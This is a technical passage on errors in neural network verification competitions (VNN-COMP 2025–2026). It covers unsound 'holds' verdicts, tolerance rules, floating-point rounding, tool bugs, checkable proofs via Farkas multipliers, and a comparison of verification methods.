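The wide network seems less robust, but the verifier's timeouts may explain the difference. If every image that timed out is robust, the true figures are 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one, so we can't tell from these results which network is more robust.

The competition used 60 of these problems, 18 of which had timed out at 1,000 seconds. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN decided 38 and Vibecheck 33.

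### Wrong verdicts in 2025

The number of errors in 2025 depends heavily on whether the organisers accepted only exact violations or allowed their tolerance of $10^{-6}$.

| Tool | Errors, exact | Errors, with tolerance | Source of the additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | SafeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
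| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | Metaroom |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors under either rule.

SobolBox returns "holds" when the range of outputs it has found lies inside the allowed region. That range is an inner set, so the verdict is not sound, and its developer describes it as "high-confidence but unsound". For example, SobolBox wrongly returns "holds" for the network with the narrow spike if the spike falls between the samples. Every sampled output is then 0, and the slope at those inputs is also 0, so the optimiser has no direction to follow.

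This happened often on SafeNLP, whose small networks classify sentences. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 problems and found that 433 properties hold. Under the exact rule, SobolBox received points for 795 "holds" verdicts. At least 362 of these contradict a counterexample from α,β-CROWN, and both tools received points for those problems. With the tolerance, 382 of the 795 "high-confidence" verdicts became errors, so nearly half were wrong.

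The error counts also include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of SobolBox's 55 errors under the exact rule are false "holds" verdicts. Of the 55 errors, 33 come from a benchmark of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, half satisfiable and half not. SobolBox received no points for any of the 50 properties that hold in this benchmark. If it had often returned "holds", it would have been right on some of them, so the 33 errors are more likely to be missing or invalid counterexamples.

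SoundnessBench tests directly for false "holds" verdicts. The team behind α,β-CROWN built its networks to have counterexamples that gradient attacks have trouble finding. All 50 problems in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so every "holds" verdict was wrong. NeuralSAT returned 12 such verdicts and CORA returned 18. Both tools received points for them under the exact rule, even though the organisers knew from the benchmark's description that the verdicts had to be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, but its developers had designed the test. The 2026 version has 60 problems, and its description no longer states that all of them are violated. This is an improvement, because a tool could do well by never returning "holds" if every problem were known to be violated.

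The final ranking hardly reflects this. According to *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025), the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place. SobolBox's total on SafeNLP fell to −54,170 points, but because a negative total counts as 0, its overall score only dropped from 593 to 529.

### NNV on CIFAR-100

NNV's 19 errors probably come from a probabilistic method, but the published reports do not confirm this. In 2025 NNV returned "holds" on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and "violated" on none. It won the benchmark under the exact rule, well ahead of α,β-CROWN.

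α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, which leaves 171 problems without one. With the tolerance, exactly 171 of NNV's verdicts were still accepted. NNV must therefore have returned "holds" on every problem without a counterexample from α,β-CROWN, including the 71 that α,β-CROWN could not decide, and also on 19 of the 29 violated ones. An outer-set method that proves 71 more properties than the leading verifier would be remarkable, and NNV proved none at all on the similar networks for Tiny ImageNet.

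NNV's developers say that their entry included a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee about random inputs, but they don't list the benchmarks it ran on. If the method ran on CIFAR-100, the 19 errors need not contradict its guarantee, which allows for rare violations. The mistake would then be reporting the result as "holds". In 2026 NNV returned 93 "holds" and 12 "violated" verdicts on this benchmark, with no errors.

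In 2025, NNV also returned "holds" on 71 of the 72 problems in an object-detection benchmark, ten more than α,β-CROWN. No tool found a violation on any of these problems, so the competition could not have exposed a wrong "holds" verdict.

### Rounding and borderline counterexamples

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add the terms of a layer in different orders. The outputs usually differ only in the last few digits, but that is enough to change the verdict for an input whose output is right at the boundary of $Y$.

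A tolerance makes it easier to accept such inputs, but it can also accept counterexamples to properties that hold. Suppose the small network must satisfy $y \le 2.0000005$. This property holds because $y$ never exceeds 2. But at the input $(1,0)$ the output is within $10^{-6}$ of a violation, so the tolerant rule accepts this input as a counterexample, and a verifier that correctly proves the property loses 150 points.

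This may have happened to PyRAT on Metaroom, a benchmark about tiny camera movements. PyRAT returned "holds" on 97 problems and "violated" on the other three, while α,β-CROWN found five violations. Under the tolerant rule, two of PyRAT's proofs counted as errors. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point errors, and the two properties may well hold exactly.

Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for 2026 under which the input must satisfy the specification exactly and the organisers replay it with a fixed version of the software that runs the network.

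- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that returned "holds" has made an error.
- If the output is only within $10^{-4}$ of a violation, the tool still gets its points, but other tools keep theirs for "holds".

This protects correct proofs, such as those PyRAT may have found, but it also lets a false "holds" verdict pass if every reported counterexample is borderline. That seems to have happened on hundreds of SafeNLP problems in 2025, so the fall in SobolBox's errors from 437 to 2 is hard to interpret. SobolBox also returned only 204 "holds" verdicts in 2026, down from 1,122, which could explain most of the fall.

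Tools could avoid much of the trouble by continuing to search after the first input that crosses the boundary. For property B, $y \le 1.5$, an attack may first reach an input with $y = 1.5000001$ and, a few steps later, one with $y = 2$, which is a violation on any reasonable machine. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research on counterexamples that remain valid across hardware, though none exists for a property whose worst violation is smaller than the rounding error.

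### Bugs

Agate's developer attributes its 955 errors in 2026 to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which made them invalid. On ACAS Xu, Agate produced invalid counterexamples for 46 of the 47 violated properties. Replaying each input exposes the problem at once, so the bug was unlikely to mislead anyone.

A bug that produces a false "holds" is more dangerous than one that produces a false "violated", because there is no counterexample to run through the network. Problems with known answers can expose such bugs. The 3-SAT benchmark includes both properties that hold and properties that are violated, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA all solved its 100 problems correctly in 2025. But NeuralSAT and CORA returned false "holds" verdicts on SoundnessBench in the same year, so a perfect result on one such benchmark is weak evidence that a program has no bugs.

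ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, tests the bounds a verifier computes for individual neurons. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the neurons' values lie within those bounds. If a verifier gave the first neuron of the small network the output range $[0,1]$, the input $(1,1)$ would reveal the mistake, because the neuron outputs 2 there. The check requires little computation, but it can miss an error that affects only rare inputs. It also doesn't detect when branch and bound loses a case from its list, since all the bounds may still be correct. ACT had 10 errors in 2026.

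Vibecheck returned 1,947 "holds" verdicts, and no competitor produced an exact counterexample to any of them. This is impressive for code that an AI wrote in two months, but it does not prove that the program is sound, because the competitors may have missed counterexamples.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make a "holds" verdict checkable by writing down why each case closed. For branch and bound this takes surprisingly little information. The search tree for property A of the small network, $y \le 2.5$, ends in three closed cases:

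| Case | Bound on $y$ | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 \le 0$ | $\tfrac12x_1 - \tfrac12x_2 + 1$ | ½ × $(x_1 \le 1)$ and ½ × $(-x_2 \le 1)$ | $y \le 2$ |
| $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \ge 0$ | $2x_1$ | 2 × $(x_1 \le 1)$ | $y \le 2$ |
| $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 × $(x_1 \le 1)$ and 1 × $(x_2 \le 1)$ | $y \le 2$ |

The proof consists of the tree and these multipliers. A checker confirms that the cases cover the whole square, that each bound follows from the network's equations and the triangle inequalities, and that no multiplier is negative. It then adds up the inequalities. The checker also needs a proof that $z_2$ lies in $[-2,2]$, because the upper line in the first case depends on that range.

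When a linear program rules out a case, its inequalities have no solution. By Farkas' lemma, adding them up with suitable non-negative multipliers then always gives a contradiction such as $0 \le -0.5$.

This also solves most of the rounding problem. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid inequality, so the verifier can find them with fast floating-point arithmetic and the checker can redo the sum with exact fractions. If rounding has slightly shifted a multiplier, the terms no longer cancel, but the checker can bound the small remainder using the input box. The resulting bound on $y$ is slightly above 2 but still far below 2.5. It can be trusted even if the verifier has bugs, as long as the checker, a much shorter program, is correct.

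The difficulty is the size of the proof. It contains a list of multipliers for every closed case, each list may have entries for every neuron, and hard problems have tens of thousands of cases. Like any certificate for "holds", these proofs can't be expected to stay short for every property.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues published *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since worked on generating and checking proofs. The competition does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal, as the organisers did the year before.

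### The network that actually runs

Even a perfect proof of this kind is about the mathematical function $N(x)$, but a deployed system runs floating-point code that computes something slightly different. Ladner and colleagues point out that using one reference machine makes the competition's verdicts reproducible, but the verdicts still depend on the implementation.

A margin can close this gap. If we can show that the deployed code never differs from $N$ by more than $e$ on the region $X$, then proving $y \le c - e$ for $N$ guarantees $y \le c$ for the code. In the small network, the exact bound of 2 leaves a margin of 0.5 for property A, so any implementation with an error below 0.5 satisfies the property. There is no margin for $y \le 2$, so whether it holds depends on the code.

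The bound $e$ has to hold for the hardware and software that will run the network, including the order in which they add numbers. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only for analysis on CPUs, although the tool can also use GPUs for speed. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic on either. Most of the "holds" verdicts in the competition therefore apply to a network that computes in exact arithmetic, and the tools that produced them are subject to rounding errors.

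### The methods side by side

The table compares the main types of method. "Scale" describes the problems they have handled in published tests, and the last column lists what someone could check without trusting the program.

| Method | Possible results | Cost | Scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and gradient attacks | violated | many runs of the network | any network that one can run | an input to replay |
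| Inner sets along one branch (UR4NNV) | violated | a fraction of a second per epoch on ACAS Xu | few inputs, since a box with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners | an input, if the program stores it |
| Outer set without splitting | holds; rarely violated | from about two runs of the network (intervals) to many linear programs (stars) | millions of parameters, if the slack is small | bounds that another program can recompute |
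| Exact reachable set | holds, violated | grows with the number of linear regions | hundreds of neurons and few inputs | all the pieces, or an input |
| Branch and bound | holds, violated | seconds to hours, up to $2^n$ cases for $n$ unstable neurons | millions of parameters, with many timeouts | a tree with multipliers, or an input |
| Random samples and conformal prediction | a limit on the share of violations, with a stated confidence | hundreds to millions of runs | any network that one can run | the samples and how they were drawn |
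| Inner sets of safe inputs (PREMAP) | a certain limit on the share of violations; holds if they cover $X$ | seconds to minutes for small control networks | few inputs, because of the volumes | polytopes and the bounds behind them |
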